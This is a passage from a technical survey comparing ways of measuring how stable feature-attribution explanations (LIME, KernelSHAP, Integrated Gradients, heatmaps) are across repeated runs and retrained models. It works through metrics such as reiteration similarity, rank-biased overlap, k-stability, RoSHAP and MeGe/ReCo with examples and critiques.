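Kiourti and colleagues reason that a measure that isolates the explainer should rank explainers in the same order for both models. Sensitivity to neighbouring training images gave different orders. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate model and fourth for the inaccurate one, and on the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. Kiourti and colleagues report that OSR gave the same order for both models on every dataset, but they show this in plots without a numerical measure of agreement.

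A ranking of explainers that stays the same across models is weak evidence that OSR isolates the explainer's faults. OSR uses raw distances, so an explainer that always returns small attribution values will tend to rank well for any model. Scale can't fully explain the steady ranking, though, because Sensitivity also uses raw distances and its rankings did change. There is also no strong reason to expect the true ranking to be the same for every model. Integrated Gradients might be steadier than another explainer on one network and less steady on the next.

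A model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons, which is a deeper problem with the definition of similarity. The loan applicant with two thousand more in income and one thousand more in debt has exactly the same score as before, so this neighbour counts as similar for any $\delta$. The correct attribution changes by 0.028, and OSR penalises the explainer for that change. In the decision-tree example, OSR would also penalise an explainer for reporting that the two branches use different features.

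The experiments don't enforce the definition strictly either. For the example images, Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta = 5$, a high value chosen to find a wide range of images. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit can lower its probability from 0.999 to 0.87, so the condition requires little more than an unchanged label. As printed, the logit term in their training objective penalises drops smaller than $\delta$ instead of larger ones. This may be a misprint, since they report that the generated images stay within the limit.

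Even so, the experiment shows that, with the usual way of choosing neighbours, a change in the model's quality alone can change which explainer looks most robust. In the same experiment, SmoothGrad ranked second in robustness but had the lowest fidelity, measured as the correlation between the summed attributions of a set of pixels and the drop in output after their removal. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had low robustness and higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether this reflects a general trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Such a trade-off would follow from the argument about faithful explanations when the models are themselves erratic.

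### Holding one side fixed

A clean separation is possible when an explainer estimates something that has an exact value. Write $\phi^*$ for the exact Shapley values and $e$ for KernelSHAP's estimation error. The change in the estimate is then

$$\hat\phi(x') - \hat\phi(x) = \bigl[\phi^*(x') - \phi^*(x)\bigr] + \bigl[e(x') - e(x)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the change in the model's behaviour, as described by Shapley values, and the second is the explainer's error. An experimenter can measure both when there are few enough features to compute $\phi^*$ from every subset of them. When there are too many, rerunning the explainer on the same input and model at least shows how much of the error is random.

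*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) applies such a control to differences between retrained models. Across 20 neural networks with different random initialisations, 380 of 435 pairs of features swapped order of importance more than 10% of the time. To check whether KernelSHAP had caused this, it was also run 20 times on a single network, each time with a different background sample of 50 records. Variation between models was about eight times as large as this sampling noise. One pair of features that was examined closely swapped in 40% of comparisons between models, but never because of sampling noise.

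This identifies sampling error but not the effect of the explainer's design, which can determine whether an explanation changes abruptly. For the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) flips the Integrated Gradients attribution from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the exact Shapley values with the same zero baseline only go from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Neither method uses sampling. The Integrated Gradients attribution changes a hundred times as much as the Shapley values for the same model and inputs, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model or the explainer is unstable.

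*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recommends that researchers name the attribution method whenever they claim that a model has stable explanations. In its example, a network that detects COVID-19 pneumonia in chest images is as accurate after fine-tuning as before, but the heatmap method Grad-CAM highlights different regions. Grad-CAM alone can't show whether the network now uses different evidence. Such a change would be more likely if methods with different designs also showed a shift, even if they disagreed on which regions matter.

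## Reiteration similarity

Reiteration similarity measures how much an explainer's output varies across repeated runs on the same input and model. Amparore and colleagues included the metric in LEAF, their open-source Python framework for evaluating explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### Comparing the lists from repeated runs

The experimenter explains one input $x$ a total of $R$ times and keeps only the list of selected features from each run. Write $\Phi(g)$ for the set of features with a nonzero weight in explanation $g$. The Jaccard similarity of two explanations is the number of features that both sets contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

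$$J(g, g') = \frac{|\Phi(g) \cap \Phi(g')|}{|\Phi(g) \cup \Phi(g')|}$$

If Monday's letter cites debt and missed payments and Tuesday's cites debt and short employment, they share one reason out of three, so $J = 1/3$. Reiteration similarity is the average of $J$ over the set $G_x$ of all $R$ explanations:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(g, g')\bigr], \quad \forall g, g' \in G_x$$

LIME sets all but $K$ weights to zero, so the sets of features it selects can be compared directly. SHAP normally gives every feature a weight, so the user first has to keep only the $K$ largest weights in each explanation. Without that step, every run would select every feature and the score would always be 1.

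Suppose three runs with $K = 4$ select the features {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first and third runs select the same features, so their similarity is 1. The second run shares three features with each of the others, out of five in either list, so its similarity to each is 0.6. The average over the three pairs is 0.73. Averaging over all nine ordered pairs, including each run paired with itself, raises this to 0.82, because the three self-pairs always have a similarity of 1.

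The formula covers all $g$ and $g'$ in the set and doesn't exclude $g = g'$, so a literal reading gives 0.82. Excluding self-comparisons gives 0.73, which fits the metric's purpose better because comparing a run with itself doesn't measure repeatability. If $s$ is the average over distinct pairs and $R$ is the number of runs, the literal version equals $s + (1 - s)/R$. The two versions differ by at most 0.02 with 50 runs, but with only two runs, lists with nothing in common would score 0 if self-comparisons are excluded and 0.5 if they are included.

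Jaccard similarity falls faster than the number of shared features. With $K = 4$, replacing one feature lowers it to 0.6, replacing two to 0.33, and replacing three to 0.14. With $K = 8$, replacing one feature lowers it only to 0.78.

The average also hides how the lists differ. If a share $p$ of the runs return list B and the rest return list A, the average over many distinct pairs is

$$1 - 2p(1 - p)\bigl(1 - J(A, B)\bigr)$$

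Amparore and colleagues plot one average similarity per record, which can't separate frequent small changes from rare large ones. An explainer that swaps one of its four features in every second run scores 0.80, and so does one that returns four completely different features in one run out of nine. The second is surely worse for an applicant who receives only one explanation and can't tell that it is the odd one out.

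### When KernelSHAP is random

The current documentation of SHAP still gives the default budget that Amparore and colleagues described in 2021, which covers every subset, and so guarantees the same output on every run, only up to 11 features. The four datasets in the LEAF experiments fall on both sides of this limit:

| Dataset | Features | Subsets | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
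| Drug consumption | 10 | 1,024 | 2,068 | All |
| Heart risk | 15 | 32,768 | 2,078 | 6% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | About 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 0.0002% |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | About $10^{84}$ | 2,606 | Practically none |

The user can change the budget. Amparore and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one example, which would cover 12 features but not 15. KernelSHAP would be exact on the heart-risk data with about 16 times the default budget. A fast model could handle that, but no practical budget would cover 279 features.

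When KernelSHAP has to sample, the regression weights favour very small and very large subsets of features, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for a version in the Alibi toolkit. For 15 features, about a third of the 2,078 draws would go to the 30 subsets that contain one or 14 features, and only about 170 to the 12,870 subsets that contain seven or eight. Two runs therefore share most of the smallest and largest subsets, but their medium-sized subsets are mostly different.

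Whether this changes the explanation depends on the model. The refused applicant's four attributions must sum to −0.18, so three well-chosen subsets are enough to determine them. The applicant scores 0.62 with only income known and the other features at their averages, 0.34 with only debt known, and 0.46 with only job tenure known. These scores give attributions of +0.12, −0.16 and −0.04, which leaves −0.10 for missed payments. Any other three subsets that determine the attributions give the same result, because each feature in a linear model contributes the same amount regardless of the others.

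Now suppose the bank deducts another 0.08 from applicants whose debt and missed payments are both above average. The attributions must then sum to −0.26, and the choice of subsets matters:

| Subsets evaluated, besides the empty and full ones | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone, debt alone, years alone | +0.12 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Income alone, missed payments alone, years alone | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
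| All the others | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

With $K = 1$, the explanation from the first draw attributes the prediction to missed payments, and the explanation from the second attributes it to debt. Real runs use thousands of subsets, so their errors are much smaller, but they still arise because each random draw covers the model's feature interactions a little differently.

Feature selection and the background data also affect the result. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP by default keeps only the top 10 features. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to select features whenever the budget covered less than a fifth of the subsets. The budget was that small for every LEAF dataset except drug consumption, so some of the variation that Amparore and colleagues measured may come from this selection. The background data have to stay fixed. Alibi can choose a smaller background set automatically,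 sometimes by random subsampling. A bank that redraws this set every morning could get different explanations from day to day, even with ten features.

None of this applies to TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample. An early draft of the LEAF paper stated that SHAP is deterministic only in theory. In the paper's public peer-review record, PeerJ's *Review History* (2021), the editor objects that TreeSHAP is deterministic in practice too. In the published version, Amparore and colleagues restrict the claim to KernelSHAP.

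### The 2021 experiments

Amparore and colleagues first explained one record from the drug-consumption data. A random forest used ten personality traits to estimate a 0.72 probability that the person was a frequent consumer of caffeine. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each, with 5,000 samples per run and $K = 4$. LIME's list of features changed between runs, while SHAP returned the same four features every time. The important features also differed between the two methods, which is unsurprising because LIME measures the effect of varying a feature near the record and SHAP measures the effect of moving it from its background value.

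They then drew 100 records from each of the four datasets and explained each record 50 times with LIME and 50 times with SHAP, for $K = 4$ and $K = 8$. They did this for six types of classifier: a linear model, logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The neural network and the support vector machine appeared hardest to explain consistently. SHAP scored slightly higher than LIME on average, but both methods gave very unstable explanations for some records.

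SHAP's higher average score is weak evidence that the method is stable in general. It necessarily scored 1 on the drug data because KernelSHAP evaluated every subset, but its explanations became unstable on the other three datasets, where it had to sample. Amparore and colleagues also conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME and that its advantage holds in practice only for data with few features.

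The result for the support vector machine also needs careful interpretation. It classified only 50% of the arrhythmia test records and 63% of the breast-cancer records correctly, while the best classifiers reached 84% and 99%. A classifier this poor may give nearly the same output for every record, so the explainer would be ranking mostly noise. Poor accuracy can't fully explain the result, however, because the support vector machine was the most accurate of the six classifiers on the drug and heart-risk data.

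Amparore and colleagues tested networks of increasing size at the request of a PeerJ reviewer, who pointed out that a single architecture was too little evidence for a general claim about neural networks. They used 500 records from the heart-risk data with $K = 4$. One series of networks had a single hidden layer of increasing width, and the other had an increasing number of five-unit layers. Reiteration similarity tended to fall as the networks became more nonlinear, but the pattern was irregular, and some of the simpler networks also gave unstable explanations. Explanations of correct and incorrect predictions were about equally repeatable.

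The decline is consistent with the loan example, since a larger network can learn more interactions for KernelSHAP to sample unevenly. LIME also depends on random samples. It fits a straight line to the points it drew, and if the model is curved, the slope depends on which points those were. It also selects features one after another, so a different early choice can change the later ones. However, accuracy in the single-layer series rose with network size, from 0.68 to 0.87, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of having learned the data better. The deeper networks are a slightly better test of size because their accuracy stayed between 0.69 and 0.72.

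### What random picks would score

When an explainer picks 8 of 10 features in every run, 0.6 is the lowest score it can get, even if it picks them at random. Any two lists of eight drawn from ten features share at least six, and six shared features out of ten give 0.6.

The average score for random picks follows from the probability that two lists share exactly $m$ features. With $F$ features in all,

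$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_{m} \frac{\binom{K}{m}\binom{F-K}{K-m}}{\binom{F}{K}} \cdot \frac{m}{2K - m}$$

The first fraction is the probability of $m$ shared features, and the second is the Jaccard similarity that results. For 4 of 10 features there are 210 possible second lists:

| Shared features | Number of lists | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.33 |
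| 3 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average over all 210 lists is 0.27. The same calculation for the other LEAF datasets gives very different chance levels:

| Dataset | Features | Chance level, $K = 4$ | Chance level, $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 10 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Heart risk | 15 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

Raw scores are therefore not comparable across values of $K$ or across datasets with different numbers of features. On the drug data with $K = 8$, an explainer that picked features at random would score about 0.67. The same score on the arrhythmia data would mean that the runs chose mostly the same features from hundreds of candidates.

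Chance agreement affects one of the paper's practical recommendations. Amparore and colleagues report that LIME was highly stable on the drug data only for linear and logistic models, and only at higher values of $K$. Some of the improvement at higher $K$ is due to the chance level, which rises from 0.27 with four features to 0.67 with eight. At $K = 10$, even random picks would score a perfect 1. A user who overlooks this could conclude that longer explanations are more trustworthy.

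A common correction for agreement measures subtracts the chance level $c$ and rescales the result, so that random picks score 0 and perfect repetition scores 1:

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

After correction for chance, a raw score of 0.80 on the drug data becomes 0.73 for $K = 4$ and 0.39 for $K = 8$. The correction assumes that a random explainer picks from all the features, which sets the chance level too low for wide datasets. Suppose a model uses only 10 of the 279 arrhythmia features, and an explainer identifies those ten but picks four of them at random. It would score 0.27, more than thirty times the nominal chance level. So even corrected scores are safest for comparing explainers on the same model and data with the same $K$.

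### The same list with opposite meanings

Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that reiteration similarity ignores the weights and ranking of the selected features. One of PeerJ's reviewers thought they understated the problem, because an explainer could reverse its entire ranking between runs and still get a high score. The reviewer called this a severe limitation, especially for models with few features, and suggested rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. The reviewer also asked them to rename the metric, because the draft called it "stability", a term other researchers use for how explanations respond to small input changes.

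Sevillano-García and Luengo-Martín (2022), in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, propose alternatives to LEAF's metrics, which they criticise on theoretical grounds. They argue that reiteration similarity depends on the externally imposed value of $K$ and penalises a change in an important feature no more than a change in a minor one. They also argue that it misses contradictions, because a feature that counts in favour of a prediction in one run and against it in the next is still treated as agreement.

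As a replacement, they compare the weights themselves. Their simpler version uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two explanations that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exact opposites:

$$\cos(\phi, \phi') = \frac{\phi \cdot \phi'}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|}$$

The REVEL robustness score is the average of this similarity over repeated explanations. For a classifier, REVEL applies it to a table with one weight for each combination of feature and class. The two approaches can give different results for the same pair of runs. In an example with four features, one output and $K = 3$, the first run gives the weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10.

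| Second run | Weights | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third features trade weights | 0.11, 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Top three change sign | −0.50, −0.30, −0.11, 0.10 | 1 | −0.94 |
| Third and fourth trade weights | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All weights double | 1.00, 0.60, 0.22, 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The second row supports the complaint about signs, because an explanation that turns three reasons for a prediction into three reasons against it should not count as a perfect repetition. REVEL's other version of the similarity also depends on the overall size of the weights, so it would lower the score in the last row.

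The third row is harder to judge. The weights have barely changed, so cosine similarity is high. But a refused applicant whose letter lists three reasons without weights would see that one of them had changed, and Jaccard similarity captures that change. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether people see the weights or only the list.

Cosine similarity has a chance level too. It averages zero for unrelated explanations if positive and negative weights are equally likely. If all weights are positive and spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated explanations with many features have a cosine of about 0.75. Such a high chance level can easily occur when the sign of the weights is discarded, as in many image heatmaps.

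Both scores also give full marks to any deterministic explainer. An explainer that always lists the first four columns of the table would score 1, and so would LIME with a fixed random seed. REVEL's guidelines state openly that deterministic methods always score 1 and that the score describes the method, not a particular explanation. In the caffeine example, SHAP was perfectly repeatable, but its local fidelity, which measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's classifications of nearby inputs, was only 0.375, against 0.762 for LIME. (Amparore and colleagues note that this measure tends to favour LIME, because LIME's fitting procedure aims at much the same target.)

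### REVEL's objections to the rest of LEAF

LEAF has four further metrics, and REVEL replaces all of them:

| LEAF metric | Objection | REVEL's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness: the number of features $K$ in the explanation | The user imposes it, so it measures nothing about the explainer | A score from 0 to 1 that rewards explanations with few strongly weighted features |
| Local concordance: 1 minus the gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's, with a minimum of 0 | It covers one output only, and every gap of 1 or more scores 0 | The distance between the two full vectors of class probabilities, divided by the largest possible distance |
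| Local fidelity: agreement on class labels near the input, measured by the F1 score | Most neighbours belong to one class, and tiny differences at the threshold count as errors | The average of the new concordance score over the neighbours |
| Prescriptivity: whether the change that the explanation recommends brings the model to its decision boundary | A boundary at 0.5 suits two classes only, and yes-or-no features can't move by fractions | Removing important features until the explanation predicts another class, then comparing its probabilities with the model's |

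The objection to local fidelity is convincing. If the model gives a neighbour a probability of 0.49 and the explanation gives it 0.51, the labels differ although the probabilities almost match. The objections about multiple classes are correct but less damaging, because Amparore and colleagues tested only two-class problems and described how to split multi-class problems into several two-class ones. PeerJ's reviewers had already noticed the fixed threshold in 2021, and one expected it to be easy to generalise.

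Sevillano-García and Luengo-Martín tested their metrics on four image datasets. They divided each image into square patches, treated the patches as features, and explained each image five times. LIME's explanations became less repeatable as the number of patches grew and more repeatable as the number of model evaluations increased. The score therefore applies to an explainer run with a particular number of evaluations, and a user can often improve it by allowing more.

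They compared REVEL with LEAF only in theory, arguing that the two sets of metrics have too little in common for an experimental comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether cosine similarity would have changed any conclusions from the 2021 experiments. Five runs per image can also easily miss rare failures. If an explainer returns a completely different list in one run out of nine, more than half of five-run tests would show no variation, while a test with 50 runs would almost certainly expose the problem.

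## Agreement of weights and rankings across repeated runs and retrained models

Suppose a credit file has 20 features, and two runs of LIME on the same applicant select the same four. The first run gives features A, B, C and D the weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The second gives them 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The Jaccard similarity of the two selected sets is 1, although the most important feature in each run is the least important of the four in the other. Cosine similarity drops only to 0.67, because all the weights are still positive. Spearman's rank correlation over the four features is −1.

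Rank correlation counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, while rank-biased overlap, which a PeerJ reviewer proposed for LEAF, gives more weight to swaps near the top.

### Rank-biased overlap

The measure comes from research on search engines, where the first result matters far more than the tenth. It compares the two lists at every depth. If $A_d$ is the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common, then

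$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The user chooses $p$, between 0 and 1, to set how fast the weight falls with depth. With $p = 0.5$, the overlap at depth 1 gets half of the total weight and the overlap at depth 2 a quarter. An explanation with four features ends at depth 4, so the user also has to make an assumption about greater depths, usually that the overlap stays at its depth-4 value.

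For the reversed lists, the overlap is 0 at depths 1 and 2, two thirds at depth 3, and 1 from depth 4 onwards. The score is $0.125 \times 2/3 + 0.125 \times 1 = 0.21$. The table compares the original order A, B, C, D with four alternatives:

| Second list | Jaccard similarity | Rank correlation | Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | 1 | −1 | 0.21 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
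| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.60 | Undefined | 0.97 |

The choice of $p$ strongly affects the scores of short lists. With $p = 0.9$, which suits long pages of search results, the completely reversed list scores 0.78 because almost three quarters of the weight falls at depth 4 and beyond, where the two lists agree trivially.

### Two stability indices for LIME

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) measures the selection of features and the size of their coefficients separately. Its Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the number of features that two runs share, divided by the number each run selects ($K$) and averaged over all pairs of runs. If three runs select {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, two pairs share three features and one pair shares four, so VSI is 0.83, while the average Jaccard similarity is 0.73. Random selection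 would give a VSI of $K$ divided by the total number of features on average, or 0.35 for 7 features out of 20.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares LIME's coefficients across runs using their standard errors, which come from the regression LIME fits. For each run that selects a feature, the experimenter computes a 95% confidence interval, the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Two runs agree on the feature if their intervals overlap. (The printed formula tests whether the union of the intervals is empty, which never happens, but the text makes clear that the intersection is meant.) The feature's score is the share of pairs that agree, and CSI is the average of these scores over features.

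VSI is 1 for the reversed lists because both runs select the same features. CSI depends on the standard errors. If every coefficient has a standard error of 0.02, none of the four pairs of intervals overlaps, and CSI is 0. With standard errors of 0.05, the intervals for B and C overlap, and CSI is 0.5. With standard errors of 0.10, all four pairs overlap, and CSI reaches its maximum of 1.

So the same two runs look more stable when the intervals around LIME's coefficients are wider. If the intervals are correct, those from two independent runs fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, however few samples LIME draws. A high CSI therefore means that the coefficients vary no more than LIME's standard errors imply, which can still be a lot. The standard errors are doubtful too, because their formula treats LIME's weights as a measure of how precise each sample is, when they measure how close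 it is to the applicant. Reports of CSI should include the width of the intervals.

Visani and colleagues tried the indices on 56,311 loans from Italian lenders, using gradient-boosted trees with 20 features. They ran LIME ten times on a client whom the model correctly classed as a good payer, keeping seven features in each explanation. One choice of kernel width (how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance) and regression penalty gave high values on both indices. A bad choice gave a different explanation on each run. Their follow-up, *OptiLIME* (2020), uses the indices to search for the most stable LIME setting that still fits the model acceptably near the input. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses them to assess its own version of LIME.

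### How many places in the ranking are reliable

A user who sees a ranked list may want to know how far down it to read. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose k-stability as an answer. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, collect the 50 scores for each feature and smooth them into a probability density. For two features with densities $p$ and $q$, they compute

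$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)\,dx}{\int \max(p, q)\,dx}$$

This is the Jaccard distance applied to the areas under two curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the areas don't overlap at all. The features are ranked by average score, and $k$ is the largest number for which every two of the top $k$ features are at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this threshold to 0.9.

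For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is $2 - 1/\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The distance reaches 0.9 when the means are $2.67\sigma$ apart. Two independent scores with means that far apart still swap order in about 3% of runs.

Suppose five features have average scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distances between neighbours in the ranking are 0.99, 0.98, 0.55 and 0.99. The top three features are well separated and the fourth is not separated from the third, so $k = 3$. But the third and fourth features change places in about 24% of runs, so only the first two places are settled. This can happen because the definition requires separation only among the top $k$ features, not between the last of them and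 the next one down.

A variant in the paper's appendix does make that check, by requiring every feature in the top group to be separated from every feature outside it. On the Churn data, LIME's top six features passed for about 60% of records, and its top four for only about 30%. Reporting six features would therefore be more reliable on this data than reporting four, even if the order within the six is uncertain.

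$k$ describes a single run, whereas averaging 50 runs would put the third and fourth features of the example in a reliable order. The distance also depends on both the average and the spread of the scores. Two features with the same average are therefore treated as separated if one has scores about twelve times as spread out as the other, even though nothing then determines which should rank first. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the distance.

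They tested four explainers on four tabular datasets, Diabetes, Heart Disease, Mobile and Churn, with 50 records from each and 50 runs per record. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which generates altered inputs that change the prediction) and a control that returns random scores. LIME and SHAP had the same background data and the same number of samples. These are the results for a random forest, worked out from the published pairwise comparisons:

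| Dataset | SHAP has higher $k$ | Tie | LIME has higher $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP also did best with a support vector machine, a decision tree and logistic regression. LIME usually beat DiCE, and DiCE was often no better than the random control. On Churn, DiCE had a higher $k$ than random scores for only 4% of records. No explainer did worse than the control, which Conti and colleagues take as evidence that the measure is well calibrated. This evidence is weak, because $k$ cannot be lower than 1 and random scores will nearly always have a $k$ of 1.

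The number of runs made little difference for the three real explainers. With only five runs, the distances on Mobile were somewhat too high, and the random control needed more runs than the others. The threshold matters more, since lowering it allows more overlap and raises $k$.

### Why SHAP leads here and did not in 2021

In Amparore and colleagues' 2021 LEAF experiments, SHAP was not generally more stable than LIME. Much of the conflict with Conti and colleagues' results comes from the size of the data. Conti and colleagues found that SHAP's attributions on Churn and Diabetes were practically identical from run to run, which they put down to the large number of samples. The diabetes records have eight features and hence only 256 subsets, few enough to evaluate every one. The two studies agree on small tables, since SHAP's attributions also repeated perfectly on Amparore and colleagues'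 ten-feature drug data.

SHAP still led on Heart Disease and Mobile, even though its scores varied. LEAF and the 2026 experiments used different measures. LEAF compared sets of four or eight features, and the features near the cutoff often have similar scores. A high $k$ requires only that the first few features be well separated. SHAP can separate its top three clearly and still pick a different eighth feature each time, and the 2026 results do show more overlap among the less important features. The feature selection in older SHAP software may also have added variation in 2021. None of the 2026 datasets has as many features as LEAF's arrhythmia data, so SHAP's lead is best treated as a result about small tables.

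### RoSHAP

Rerunning only the explainer does not show how attributions vary with the data used to train the model. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, show this variation on the Golub leukaemia data, which have 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. They split the data into training and test sets in three ways. All three models classified the test samples perfectly, but their top three genes differed.

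RoSHAP ranks features by how they perform over many such models. Each round draws a random sample of the records with replacement, fits a new model to it and computes SHAP values for the records left out. Adding up the absolute SHAP values of feature $j$ over those records gives a total, $U_j$. After all the rounds, the score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

$P_{0j}$ is the share of rounds in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. The fraction is the product of $m_j$, which measures strength, and $m_j/s_j$, which measures steadiness.

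Suppose debt has a median total of 10, a standard deviation of 2, and no zeros in any round. It scores $100/2 = 50$. Income has a higher median, 12, but a standard deviation of 6 and a zero in one round out of five, so it scores $0.8 \times 144/6 \approx 19$. Debt ranks above income, as intended. But because the score divides by $s_j$, a very weak feature can rank first if it is steady enough. A third feature with a median of only 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 100.

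Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 records with 1,000 features, ten of which carried signal. After 1,000 rounds, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12 and the lowest at 85th. After ten rounds, it also had eight in the top 12, but the lowest was 317th. Ordinary SHAP on a single model gave zero importance to the strongest signal. Xiang and colleagues count four signals in its top 12, but a fifth is in 12th place in their results. A single run of LIME found six.

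The simulation is good evidence for refitting the model more than once. It is weaker evidence for the RoSHAP formula, because it compares many rounds of RoSHAP with one round of each other method. Averaging plain SHAP values over the same 1,000 models might have worked just as well.

On real data, nobody knows which features are important, so Xiang and colleagues retrained models on only each method's top features and compared the models' predictions. On the Golub data, the model trained on RoSHAP's top genes had strong accuracy. On Musk, a molecule dataset with 166 features, all methods did about equally well, probably because many features carry similar information. Xiang and colleagues also fitted 50 vision transformers to resampled CIFAR-10 images. For one picture of a ship, the most important patch was on the water in one round and on the hull in another, while the map that combined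 all rounds highlighted the hull.

For tabular data, RoSHAP produces one ranking for a whole dataset, so a refused applicant can't use it to find out which features counted in their own case. These tests explain the tree models with tree-based SHAP explainers, which don't need random sampling, so nearly all the variation comes from the data and the refitted models.

### MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, had already scored variation between models. They divide the images into five parts and train five models, each on four parts, so each image is left out of the training of exactly one model. For each image, they generate an explanation map from every model and compare the map from the model not trained on that image with each of the other four. The distance between two maps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

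Distances go into one set, $S^=$, if both models classify the image correctly, and into another, $S^{\neq}$, if only one does. Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses the first set:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean distance in } S^=}$$

If the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, MeGe is $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$. Higher values mean that the explanation depends less on whether the image was in the training data.

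Taking the absolute value of the rank correlation is a mistake here, because a map that ranks all pixels in the opposite order has a correlation of −1 and therefore a distance of 0, which counts as perfect agreement with the original. The published scores also don't match the definition. A distance of at most 1 keeps MeGe at 0.5 or above, but Fel and colleagues report values as low as 0.36, so they must have used some other distance or scaling in the experiments.

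Relative consistency (ReCo) uses both sets. Fel and colleagues argue that one explanation can't account for two contradictory predictions, so maps should lie farther apart when one of the models is wrong. ReCo looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\;\bigl[\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\bigr]$$

TPR is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from $S^=$, and TNR is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from $S^{\neq}$. Suppose $S^=$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where both models are right, and $S^{\neq}$ contains 0.4 and 0.6, where one is wrong. At $\gamma = 0.5$, four of the five distances up to the threshold come from $S^=$, and the only distance above it comes from $S^{\neq}$. This gives $\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1 = 0.8 + 1 - 1 = 0.8$, the highest value for any threshold.

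Despite their names, these two shares differ from the usual true positive and true negative rates, which divide by the size of each set. If 90 distances come from $S^=$ and 10 from $S^{\neq}$, and the largest is from $S^{\neq}$, a threshold just below it gives $90/99 + 1/1 - 1 = 0.91$, whereas the usual rates would give 0.10. Under the printed formula, ReCo therefore depends on the models' accuracy, although Fel and colleagues say it doesn't.

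ReCo's requirement is also too strict for heatmaps, which show where the evidence for a prediction is in an image but not what that evidence is. Two models can both use an animal's face to classify it, even if one predicts a cat and the other a dog.

As a check, Fel and colleagues damaged their models by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage increased, while a standard fidelity measure hardly changed. That is a useful property, since an explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing. These are their 2020 results on CIFAR-10:

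| Explainer | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

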